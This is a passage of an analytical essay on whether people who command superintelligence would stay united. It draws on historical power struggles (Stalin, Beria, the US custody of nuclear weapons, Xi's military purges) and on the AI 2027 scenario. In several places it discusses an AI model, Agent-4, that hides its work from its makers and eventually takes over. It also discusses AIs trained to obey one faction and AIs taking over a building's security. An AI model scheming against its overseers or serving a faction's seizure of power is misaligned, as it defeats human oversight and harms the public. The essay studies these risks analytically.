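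The government's dependence on a laboratory's staff could end quickly, because an AI that can do the laboratory's research can also explain how to run the laboratory. If officials captured a system that would obey them, they might need its makers for a few weeks instead of several years. Whether it obeyed would depend heavily on how it had been trained. A model with a specification like Claude's should refuse to help people who had seized it illegally, so it might cooperate with a president who had a lawful order but not with a general who had a stolen copy. A laboratory that expected a raid could also try to train its AI to obey only the laboratory's executives. To prevent that, the government would have to inspect the training long before it had any reason to seize the laboratory.

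When the state acts therefore matters more than how strong it normally is relative to the laboratory. Its chances are best while the laboratory still needs outside electricity, chips and protection, but that is also when officials are least likely to see a reason to act. If they wait until the AI is obviously decisive, its owners may be able to outmanoeuvre them in court, in Congress or by hacking the systems the armed forces rely on.

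If the government took over the lab, the contest would continue inside the government. Directors, investors and safety staff would lose most of their influence to generals, intelligence chiefs and presidential advisers. These officials are rivals, but the president can dismiss any of them, so they would find it harder than a company's factions to check one another. Nationalisation could therefore bring one-person rule closer, even if it was meant to take a dangerous technology away from one chief executive. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a second approval, from someone the president cannot dismiss, before anyone used the AI against people or other governments. Presidents would probably object that this interfered with their command of the armed forces, and the courts would have to decide.

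## What happened when earlier ruling groups divided

A split in the winning group might stop anyone from ruling permanently, or it might only decide which member does. Nobody has yet fought over a superintelligence, but many ruling groups have fought among themselves for control of states, including some with nuclear weapons.

### How autocrats lose power

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on 316 authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by unconstitutional means. Of the 303 whose manner of fall is clear, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings brought down 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Removal by insiders is still the most common outcome after excluding leaders who lasted less than a year.

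The 68% is a share of forced exits, not the chance that an autocrat's colleagues will succeed in removing him. Svolik's 316 leaders exclude those who died naturally in office, as Stalin and Mao did, and those who handed over power by election, inheritance or the vote of a ruling body. Established autocrats, whose allies can no longer remove them, usually lose power for reasons unrelated to those allies. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Svolik expects few leaders to become established, but expects some to do so in every kind of dictatorship.

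The figure also doesn't separate changes of ruler from changes of regime. In Tunisia in 1987, the prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, pushed out an elderly president, kept the ruling party and governed for another 23 years. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 banned his party. Svolik counts both as coups, although only the Ghanaian one ended the system the leader had built.

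### Stalin and the power to appoint

Lenin's illness in 1922 left the Soviet Union with a collective leadership. By mid-1924, a few months after his death, the Politburo had seven full members, most of whom controlled something the others needed.

| Member | What he controlled in 1924 | When he lost his full seat |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin | Party appointments | Never |
| Lev Kamenev | The Moscow party | January 1926 |
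| Grigory Zinoviev | The Leningrad party and the Communist International | July 1926 |
| Leon Trotsky | The Red Army | October 1926 |
| Nikolai Bukharin | *Pravda*, the party newspaper | November 1929 |
| Mikhail Tomsky | The trade unions | July 1930 |
| Alexei Rykov | The government, as premier | December 1930 |

Stalin became general secretary in April 1922, a post his colleagues thought of as office work. His staff filled thousands of party jobs, including those of the provincial secretaries, who had a large say in who went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and could dismiss the general secretary. Over time, more and more of the people who could remove Stalin owed their careers to him.

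Lenin noticed the danger and in January 1923 dictated a note recommending that the party move Stalin to another post. The Central Committee discussed it in May 1924, but Zinoviev and Kamenev feared Trotsky more and argued for keeping Stalin where he was.

Trotsky headed the army but never used it against his rivals. In December 1923, a supporter who ran the army's political department hinted that soldiers might come to Trotsky's defence, and the party leadership replaced that supporter within weeks. Trotsky gave up the war ministry in January 1925. When Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin later that year, they lost the main vote at the party congress by 559 to 65. Even the delegates from Moscow, Kamenev's base, voted against him, because a new local secretary had sided with Stalin. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky helped Stalin defeat all three men, so they had no allies left when he turned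 on them in 1928 over how to get grain from the peasants.

Stalin could fill the seats of expelled colleagues with his own supporters, so each expulsion made him stronger, and the others underestimated him until it was too late to combine against him. Under the theory of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which does not include such replacements, a group of seven with roughly equal power should have been safe.

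Stalin could still have been removed after he won in 1929. He gained what a historian quoted by Svolik calls "limitless power over the fate of every Soviet official" only after the purges of 1936 to 1938. It took him about seven years to defeat his rivals and about seven more to secure himself against removal. By the end of 1940 the other six leaders were all dead, five by execution or murder and Tomsky by suicide. The one-party state, which all seven had wanted to keep, continued throughout.

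### The arrest of Beria

When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria seemed to be the most powerful of his heirs. He had overseen the Soviet atomic project since August 1945, including its first bomb test in 1949. He now also ran a ministry that combined the ordinary and secret police, guarded the Kremlin, and could tap his colleagues' telephones.

Nikita Khrushchev, the leading party secretary, organised the plot against Beria. The Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, had ten full members, so Khrushchev had to sound out or work around the eight besides himself and Beria. Any of them could have saved himself by warning Beria. But they all had reason to fear Beria's files, and the army had hated the secret police since the purges.

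On 26 June, the defence minister had armed officers driven past Beria's guards and into the Kremlin. They waited near the room where the leaders were meeting. When the premier, Georgy Malenkov, gave a signal, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the others came in and arrested Beria. Troops and tanks entered Moscow, and after dark the officers smuggled him out to a military prison. A special court condemned him in December, and a general shot him the same day. Most of the details come from the men who won, whose accounts differ on who was brave and who hesitated.

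Beria's nuclear weapons could not help him during his arrest. His police might have, but they didn't learn of it in time, and they accepted a new minister at once. On the same day, the other leaders abolished his atomic committee and gave its work to a new ministry. The scientists tested their first thermonuclear weapon 47 days later. Beria had been a ruthless and effective manager, but the laboratories and factories belonged to the state and kept working after the leaders replaced him.

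Beria's fall in 1953 made later splits less deadly. In 1957 most of the Presidium voted to remove Khrushchev. He appealed to the larger Central Committee, where he had many supporters, and Zhukov sent military aircraft to bring members to Moscow in time to save him. Malenkov, who had sided against him, was soon managing a power station in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension. The division of 1953 helped prevent one man from entrenching himself, and for the rest of the Soviet period others in the party might be able to remove the leader. But it did little to end the party's rule, and nobody outside the party could remove it from power until 1991.

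### Who kept the American bomb

The American army had built the first atomic bombs under General Leslie Groves and hoped to keep a large share of control after the war. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, instead gave the bombs, factories and nuclear material to a commission of five civilians. The armed forces got a liaison committee whose objections could go up to the president, who could also order the commission to hand over weapons.

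Soldiers guarded the sites where American atomic bombs were stored, while the Atomic Energy Commission's staff kept the nuclear cores, without which the bombs would not work, so neither group could use a bomb alone. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked President Truman to transfer the weapons to the military. Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

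Civilians gradually lost custody of the bombs anyway. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman sent the air force nine bombs with their cores. Civilian custody had made sense for a few dozen bombs in a vault. It was too slow for thousands on alert, because bombers and missiles had to be ready to leave within minutes, so by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

The president kept the legal authority to order a nuclear attack no matter who stored the weapons. But custody affected what an officer could do without an order. This mattered more after President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in an emergency. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe. The people holding a weapon then needed a code from someone else, which restored some of the separation that the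 storage sites had once provided.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, had prestige and knowledge but no lasting control over the project. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. In October 1949 they opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three months later President Truman ordered one. Oppenheimer's enemies in the air force and the commission came to see him as an obstacle. After a former congressional aide said he was probably a Soviet agent, President Eisenhower cut him off from secret information in December 1953. After a hearing of nearly four weeks, the commission voted 4–1 on 29 June 1954 to withdraw his security clearance.

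Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to end the day after the commissioners voted to revoke his security clearance. They could have let the contract lapse, so the vote looks more like an attempt to destroy his influence than to protect secrets. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair. Many Los Alamos scientists had protested in 1954, but the laboratory kept working. Excluding Oppenheimer in 1943 would have done far more harm, because by 1954 hundreds of people knew how to design nuclear weapons and a second weapons laboratory had been open for two years.

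None of these disputes endangered the constitution. Truman's party lost the 1952 presidential election, and control of the bomb passed to his opponents with the office. The American monopoly had already ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Custody of the cores in New Mexico had no bearing on that.

### Xi and his generals

China's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, including the Rocket Force, which controls the country's nuclear missiles. Xi Jinping chairs it. The commission had seven members after the 2022 party congress and now has two.

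Xi began his current campaign against military corruption in mid-2023, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026), which calls it the biggest military purge in half a century. Early targets included officers who bought equipment for the Rocket Force. In May 2026, courts gave two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, suspended death sentences for corruption, according to Confirmado's *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026). In China, such sentences usually mean life in prison. Wei had once commanded the Rocket Force, and Li had been on the Central Military Commission. Two more commission members, He Weidong and Miao Hua, lost their seats in 2025.

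The campaign then reached Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, whose father had been a close friend of Xi's father. Analysts had long considered him Xi's closest military ally (The Straits Times, *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). In January 2026 the authorities announced they were investigating Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff. Both lost their seats on the state commission in August. According to the official account, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the Politburo expelled them from the party in September for disloyalty, forming "self-serving cliques" and taking huge bribes, and sent their cases to military prosecutors.

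Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) reported that the Central Committee confirmed a record 33 expulsions on 29 October, including Zhang's. Only 162 full members attended, according to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), compared with the 205 elected at the 2022 party congress. Zhang Shengmin, the one general left on the commission, joined the Politburo at the same meeting. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) notes that he also helps run the body that investigates other officers.

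The removals go well below the commission. CSIS (2026), a think tank in Washington, lists 101 senior officers whom Xi has purged or may have purged since 2022. KEYT reported that the authorities had confirmed 36 of the purges by February and that the other 65 officers were missing or under suspicion. Allowing for posts that lost more than one holder, these cases affected 52% of the 176 most senior positions. Fravel's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* divides those positions into six seats on the commission, 25 posts at the level of a theatre commander and 145 at the level of a deputy.

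Outsiders can't tell whether they are watching a faction fight. Some of the generals may just have been corrupt, and the careers of many who fell are consistent with an attempt to make the armed forces more effective. Zhang may have resisted Xi, or may only have become important enough to worry him. The official charges mention both money and disloyalty, and only the people who brought them have seen the evidence. Foreign observers have so little information that in November they identified the new regional commanders from insignia and seating arrangements, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

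China's Central Military Commission has only two members left, and they are very unequal in standing. Joel Wuthnow, writing in a collection by Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), concludes that it has "ceased to function as an effective decisionmaking body". James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, told The Straits Times that Xi Jinping will keep decisive control of the armed forces and, through them, of the party. He does not expect the commission's empty seats to be filled before the next party congress in late 2027. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, rejects the idea that Xi has concentrated personal power and says the armed forces have always answered to the party.

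Xi may have weakened the military by gaining this control. Zhang was the most senior officer who had fought in a war, against Vietnam in 1979. Ruby Osman, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks routine operations have continued as normal but that a complex one, such as a full-scale attack on Taiwan, would probably suffer. A leader who fears colleagues more than foreign enemies might accept a weaker military.

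China also shows that a power-sharing arrangement can look settled for a long time before it fails. In 2012 Svolik cited it as a dictatorship where leadership changes had become regular and institutionalised. Xi took over the party that November, abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and is now likely to get a fourth term as party leader. The party's committees still exist, as the Soviet ones did under Stalin. Only an attempt to remove Xi would show for certain whether he is an established autocrat, but the apparent lack of resistance when he removed his top general suggests that he is close to being one.

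### What carries over to AI

Four famous episodes are not a representative sample, and three of them happened in one-party communist states. They also differ greatly from a struggle over superintelligence, because nuclear weapons can't act, give advice or do a soldier's job, and the people who fought over them already governed a country.

The winners already governed, so they had good reason to preserve the party or the constitution that gave their offices value. Factions in a state that controlled superintelligence would probably do the same, fighting over the top position but leaving the governing institutions intact. A laboratory has no such institutions to inherit. If its founders fell out before they had any hold on a country, rivals could catch up or the government could step in, and perhaps nobody would end up ruling permanently. A split is therefore more likely to prevent permanent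 rule if it happens early and in a company.

Beria, Oppenheimer and the Rocket Force's commanders managed the decisive weapon without gaining command of it. That is reassuring about the heads of AI projects only if AI resembles a bomb. If Khrushchev's plot against Beria required eight risky conversations, each with a 5% chance of reaching Beria, it had a 66% chance of staying secret. If an AI that listened to every telephone and meeting had raised the risk to 25% per conversation, the chance of secrecy would have fallen to 10%. Beria already had informers and wiretaps, and they didn't save him. An AI loyal to him would have made a greater difference at the Kremlin gate, where it could have searched the cars and refused to let in the officers who came to arrest him.

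The head of an AI project could still be arrested, as Beria was in 1953, as long as people guard the doors and can cut the power. The officers making the arrest would have to act before the AI took over the building's security, and would preferably plan it away from microphones. The army's role in Beria's arrest also suggests that whoever commands the remaining human soldiers will have a lot of influence over the outcome, even if they don't understand the AI.

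Stalin's method of filling posts with loyalists would work better with AI than it did with people. He had to find thousands of reliable officials, wait for vacancies and hope that the appointees stayed grateful. Someone who decides which AI model fills each post could replace a whole ministry's staff in one update. Colleagues who want to avoid the fate of Zinoviev and Bukharin should therefore take the choice of models, and the training that determines whom the models obey, as seriously as command of an army, even though both will probably look like technical matters, as the general secretary's job looked like paperwork.

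A laboratory's researchers could also be excluded much as Oppenheimer was. The state took about ten years to stop needing him, but AI could make the researchers dispensable within months. Their protests would then have as little effect as those at Los Alamos in 1954, unless they had already obtained some formal power.

The American system of custody is harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can count bombs, and a bomb's core can only be in one place. Copying model weights leaves the original where it was, so the civilians in charge might never know they had lost their monopoly. Data centres are a better equivalent of the storage sites, because they are large, need a lot of electricity and can't be duplicated overnight. One body could guard them while another held the codes needed to run the most capable models, as long as those models could not run anywhere else. Truman's successors gave up divided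 custody when it became too slow for the weapons, and a government in an AI race would face the same pressure to give both the data centres and the codes to whoever could act fastest.

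## How long must the winners stay united?

Stalin took about seven years to defeat his rivals and about seven more to make himself impossible to remove. People who commanded superintelligence might entrench themselves much faster, which would leave them less time to fall out. A split could prevent permanent rule only if it came before the winners became impossible to remove.

### A race between two durations

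A coalition with a constant 10% chance of breaking up each year has an 81% chance of surviving two years, but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty. If the yearly chance is 50%, the coalition still has a 71% chance of surviving six months. At these rates, a bitterly divided coalition is more likely to last six months than a fairly friendly one is to last twenty years. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows the yearly risk for a group in command of superintelligence.

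The risk of a split would rise around elections, illnesses and the arrival of new models. It would also rise as entrenchment approached, since someone who expects to lose all leverage in March has a strong reason to act in February.

The average risk of breakup can also fall without any coalition becoming safer. If half of all coalitions have a 5% chance of breaking up each year and the other half have a 60% chance, about a third will break up in the first year. Only 13% of those that survive the first two years will break up in the third, because most of the high-risk coalitions will already be gone.

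### Why the first months may be the most dangerous

In the original version of selectorate theory, a new leader knows at once which supporters to keep. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita assume instead that a leader takes power with whatever help is available and only gradually learns which supporters are trustworthy. The supporters try to seem trustworthy, and the leader assures all of them that they are safe, including those about to be dismissed.

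For example, a leader might turn out to favour 40% of the original supporters and have a 50% chance in each period of identifying and dismissing each of the others. A remaining supporter's risk of dismissal is then 30% in the first period, 21% in the second and 14% in the third. By the sixth it is only 2%, and 58% of the original supporters have gone. Those who remain can feel fairly secure. They expect to be rewarded for as long as the leader lasts, so they will accept smaller rewards for defending the leader.

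The model predicts that leaders provide less the longer they stay in power, and that private goods make up a growing share of what they provide. Melnick and colleagues tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Between a leader's first and tenth year, total rewards fell by about 0.13 standard deviations, freedom of assembly fell by about 0.20, and torture increased. These effects are small compared with those of coalition size, and most were no longer statistically significant when the tests compared each leader only with their own other years in power. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between leaders who last and leaders who don't.

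More importantly for a winning group, the model predicts that a leader's risk of removal falls with time in office. Melnick and colleagues do not test this but report robust support for it, citing *Anticipating Instability*, a 2025 book by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. A related model in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) implies that loyalty grows most where the winning coalition is small, as it would be in almost any AI project.

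If the first months are the most dangerous, a quick route to entrenchment is less safe than the constant-risk figures suggest, because all of it falls within those months. A slow route is less hopeless than the figures suggest. For example, a coalition might have a 6% chance of breaking up in each of its first six months and a 1% chance in each month after that. It would then have a 69% chance of surviving the first six months and a 58% chance of surviving two years, compared with a 23% chance of surviving two years if the risk stayed at 6% a month.

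AI could shorten the dangerous phase. A leader whose AI read every message and listened to every meeting might have a 90% chance of recognising an unreliable supporter in each period, instead of 50%. In the example, the risk of dismissal would then be 54% in the first period, 12% in the second and 1% in the third. Supporters who knew this would have to act almost immediately if they were going to act at all.

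In the model, supporters who have kept their places for years feel safe because they can infer that the leader likes them. But in an AI project, the leader might like them and still replace them with AI. The risk of a split could then start high, fall as the inner circle settled down, and rise again when its members saw that they were about to become unnecessary.

### An oversight committee in 2027 and 2028

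*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, includes a committee that stays united long enough to command superintelligence. In October 2027, a whistleblower tells the New York Times that Agent-4, the best model of the fictional company OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. The White House, which also fears that the company is becoming too powerful, expands its contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense employee protests.

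The committee must then decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In one ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, and the AI eventually takes over. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers find out what Agent-4 has been hiding, and OpenBrain shuts it down. In either ending, two members switching sides would have reversed the decision.

In the second ending, the president merges the five next-largest American AI companies into OpenBrain in November 2027, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It makes three rules to restrain its members. The full committee must approve any change to the model specification, its orders outrank those of any individual, and every member can read the records of everyone's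 conversations with the AI. OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence by April 2028, six months after the White House created the committee.

Several groups could have broken away before then:

| Date in the scenario | Who could have broken away | What kept them in |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's employees | The White House left their chief executive in place |
| October 2027 | The four members who voted against slowing down | OpenBrain did not shut down Agent-4 at once |
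| November 2027 | The heads of the smaller companies, who could have sued or refused to sell their computing power | They got places in the merged project |
| November 2027 | Executives and security staff who dreamed of making the AI secretly loyal to them | They feared betrayal by allies or by the AI, whose reasoning others could read |
| March 2028 | Members who supported different presidential candidates | Both parties got equal access to the AI, partly because somebody might otherwise have alerted the public |

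Each of these explanations is plausible, but the committee survives only if all of them hold. If each of the five groups independently had a 90% chance of staying in, the chance that all five stayed would be about 59%.

The heads of the smaller companies may be the least convincing case. They accept token payments for their computers and a share in a committee that can outvote them, even though they could probably have delayed the president in court for months. A chief executive who understood that superintelligence was months away would have a strong reason to do so.

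*AI 2027* also leaves out the most important quarrel, the one within the committee. Its appendix on who rules the future explains that the committee can't hold such power indefinitely while ordinary democratic politics continues. Eventually it must either give up control of the AI or use it to subvert democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. Since the AI could have foreseen this, the appendix concludes that the members would most likely have fought it out in 2028, within about 15 months of the committee's creation. The main story includes that year's election and peace treaty, but no such fight. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a version with a power struggle inside the committee.

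A fight in 2028 might still come early enough to affect the outcome. Committee members who wanted to preserve democracy could alert Congress, which would be nearly powerless against a united committee but not against a divided one whose AI served both sides. Control might then spread to Congress and later to the public. But the members who opposed democracy could also win, with a superintelligence advising them on how to do so safely.

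Kokotajlo and his co-writers recommend neither ending. They wrote the slowdown ending second, as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and they think its technical assumptions are optimistic. The AI Futures Project has since called the committee's extreme concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" feature of that ending. The date was also less firm than the title suggests, since a later note on the *AI 2027* website explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI and the middle estimates were somewhat later. The committee therefore helps identify where a coalition could split, but its survival in the scenario is not evidence that a real coalition would stay united.

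### How soon could the winners be secure?

The shortest estimates assume that AI research speeds itself up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, in that case, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. The project could give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing it to elected leaders, but nobody could make it do so. How likely the project is to gain this much power depends on how fast AI progresses, how long that progress lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders.

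Recent evidence points to a fast start. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, they had raised the figure to 75%.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. This put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues now think that, if nobody deliberately slows down, there will probably be an AI researcher in 2027 so good that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers. Less than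 three months earlier, even the one who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. One simple model they cite gives superintelligence in about a year, provided AI can keep improving its own software fast enough. Forecasts that change this much in three months are a poor guide to the exact date, but a winning group could plausibly need to stay united for months rather than decades before its AI became superintelligent.

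A group can have superintelligence without being entrenched. Forethought's list of possible outcomes begins with "not much", in which AI progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope. Even if software improves very quickly, building factories and armies could add years to the time between superintelligence and entrenchment.

*AI 2027* estimates that converting 10% of American car factories would yield perhaps 100,000 robots a month. In its scenario, superintelligent managers reach a million a month within a few months. That would mean converting industry about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. Most of the robots go to factories and building sites, and in May 2028 the robot army is still much smaller than human armies.

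If a fifth of the robots went to the armed forces, building two million robot soldiers would take 10 months at the higher rate and 100 months at the lower. A coalition with a 10% yearly chance of breaking up would have a 92% chance of lasting 10 months and a 42% chance of lasting 100. So the speed of manufacturing could affect the outcome as much as the speed of AI research.

A winning group might not need enough robots to match an army. It could use persuasion, hacking or better weapons, and a state already has soldiers. But soldiers can disobey, so a leader who relied on them would still need supporters. Even the hostile AI in the other ending of *AI 2027* decides against an open coup in late 2027, because people could probably still switch it off.

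Foreign governments could also lengthen the race. Forethought suggests they could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts of chip-making machines, unless the leading country shared the model weights. An international project would be harder to threaten this way because it could include the whole chip supply chain. It would also include more governments that might come into conflict with each other, which Forethought counts as an advantage because one member could resist another that became authoritarian.

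### Rivals as a refuge for defectors

Close competitors make a split more likely by giving unhappy insiders somewhere to go. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the leader has promised a faction a tenth of it, but the faction sees only a 40% chance that the leader will keep the promise. Staying is then worth 4 to the faction. If a rival laboratory offers it a quarter of the prize and has a 20% chance of overtaking the leader, leaving is worth 5. The faction's knowledge might raise the rival's chance to 30%, making leaving worth 7.5.

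A good alternative may lead to better terms for insiders rather than a split, because the leader can respond by offering them a safer share. OpenAI's staff, for example, got their way in 2023 without having to move to Microsoft. But insiders may not believe the offer if the leader cannot make a binding promise.

The leader can also get further ahead or remove the rivals. If the rival's chance of overtaking falls to 10%, leaving is worth only 2.5, or 3.75 if the faction's knowledge still makes the same proportional difference, so the faction stays. The merger in *AI 2027* has this effect. Before November 2027, a disaffected OpenBrain researcher could join an American competitor that was months behind. Afterwards, the researcher could still resign or talk to the press, but could do similar work only for China, which would be frightening and probably criminal. Buying up or closing down the competition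 therefore looks like a victory for all the insiders, but it may be one of the last moves they can recognise as a threat to themselves.

Fear of a foreign rival can instead hold together a coalition that would otherwise split, at least until the coalition has beaten that rival. In *AI 2027*, people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that a slowdown would give China the lead. Anyone who broke up the coalition would be accused of doing the same.

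Rivals at home matter more for the outcome because they shorten the time the coalition is likely to last, by tempting insiders to leave, and lengthen the time it needs to last, since they have to be dealt with before anyone is secure. If competition raised the yearly risk of a break from 10% to 30% and extended the race from one year to four, the coalition's chance of lasting through the race would fall from 90% to 24%.

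### What could reopen a settled bargain

Entrenched rulers can still die. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, worked out how illness weakens loyalty. If h is the chance that the leader lives to the next period, a supporter's chance of keeping a place by staying loyal is:

h + (1 − h) × W/S

In the party state, where the leader needs ten supporters and can choose from 1,000 people, a supporter's chance of staying in the ruling group falls from 100% under a healthy leader to about 51% under one with an even chance of surviving. In the secret project, where the leader needs ten of the twelve people, it falls only to 92%. Supporters who are easy to replace therefore have the most to fear from a succession.

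To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied leaders with chronic illnesses, such as cancer, that people around them would probably have noticed. The expectation that a leader would soon die greatly increased the risk of overthrow, especially where the winning coalition was small. When the Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines were chronically ill, supporters who might have put down a revolt let it succeed.

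A sick leader can try to hide the illness, but this may become harder if colleagues have AI that notices small changes in the leader's voice or walk. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also expect dying leaders to bring more people into the winning coalition, because this wins support now and leaves the burden to a successor.

An entrenched leader with a loyal AI would not need human supporters, who could desert. Superintelligent medicine might postpone the leader's death for a long time, but someone would still have to inherit control of the AI. A named heir would have a reason to hope the leader died early, and leaving the heir unnamed would make a fight over the succession more likely. An AI trained to enforce the succession could prevent that fight if its instructions covered the case, but two heirs might interpret them differently.

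New members could reopen a bargain between equals. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, three equally powerful members are safe from one another, but if they admit a fourth, any three can expel the other. Population growth could cause similar trouble in a coalition of countries if votes followed population. Forethought points out that digital people or artificial wombs could make populations grow very fast, and a country with 40% of the people could get 57% of the votes by doubling its own population once. Forethought therefore recommends fixing each country's votes, but concedes that this could become very unfair. If one country's population doubled ten times, each of its citizens would have about a thousandth of their original voting weight.

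Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate it after a set number of years. This is sensible, because nobody yet knows how to design a good world government. But the renegotiation would give every faction a date to prepare for. A member that had become dominant by then could ignore the promise, and a member that expected to lose might try to seize control beforehand. The arrangement would have to keep the members roughly equal until then.

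Expansion into space would add more wealth than the original members had divided. *AI 2027* lists property rights in space among the questions people would still have to decide collectively after superintelligence. A deal about Earth's resources might not cover space, and whoever launched first could gain a lasting lead. If each member's robot economy doubled every year, one that started three years before the others would stay eight times as large as each of them until it ran out of room.

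Distance would make cheating harder to punish. The nearest star system is about four light years away, so if a colony there broke the agreement, no one on Earth would find out for about four years, and any response would take at least four more to arrive. The members would have to agree on the rules, and on who controlled the AI that enforced them, before the first ships left.
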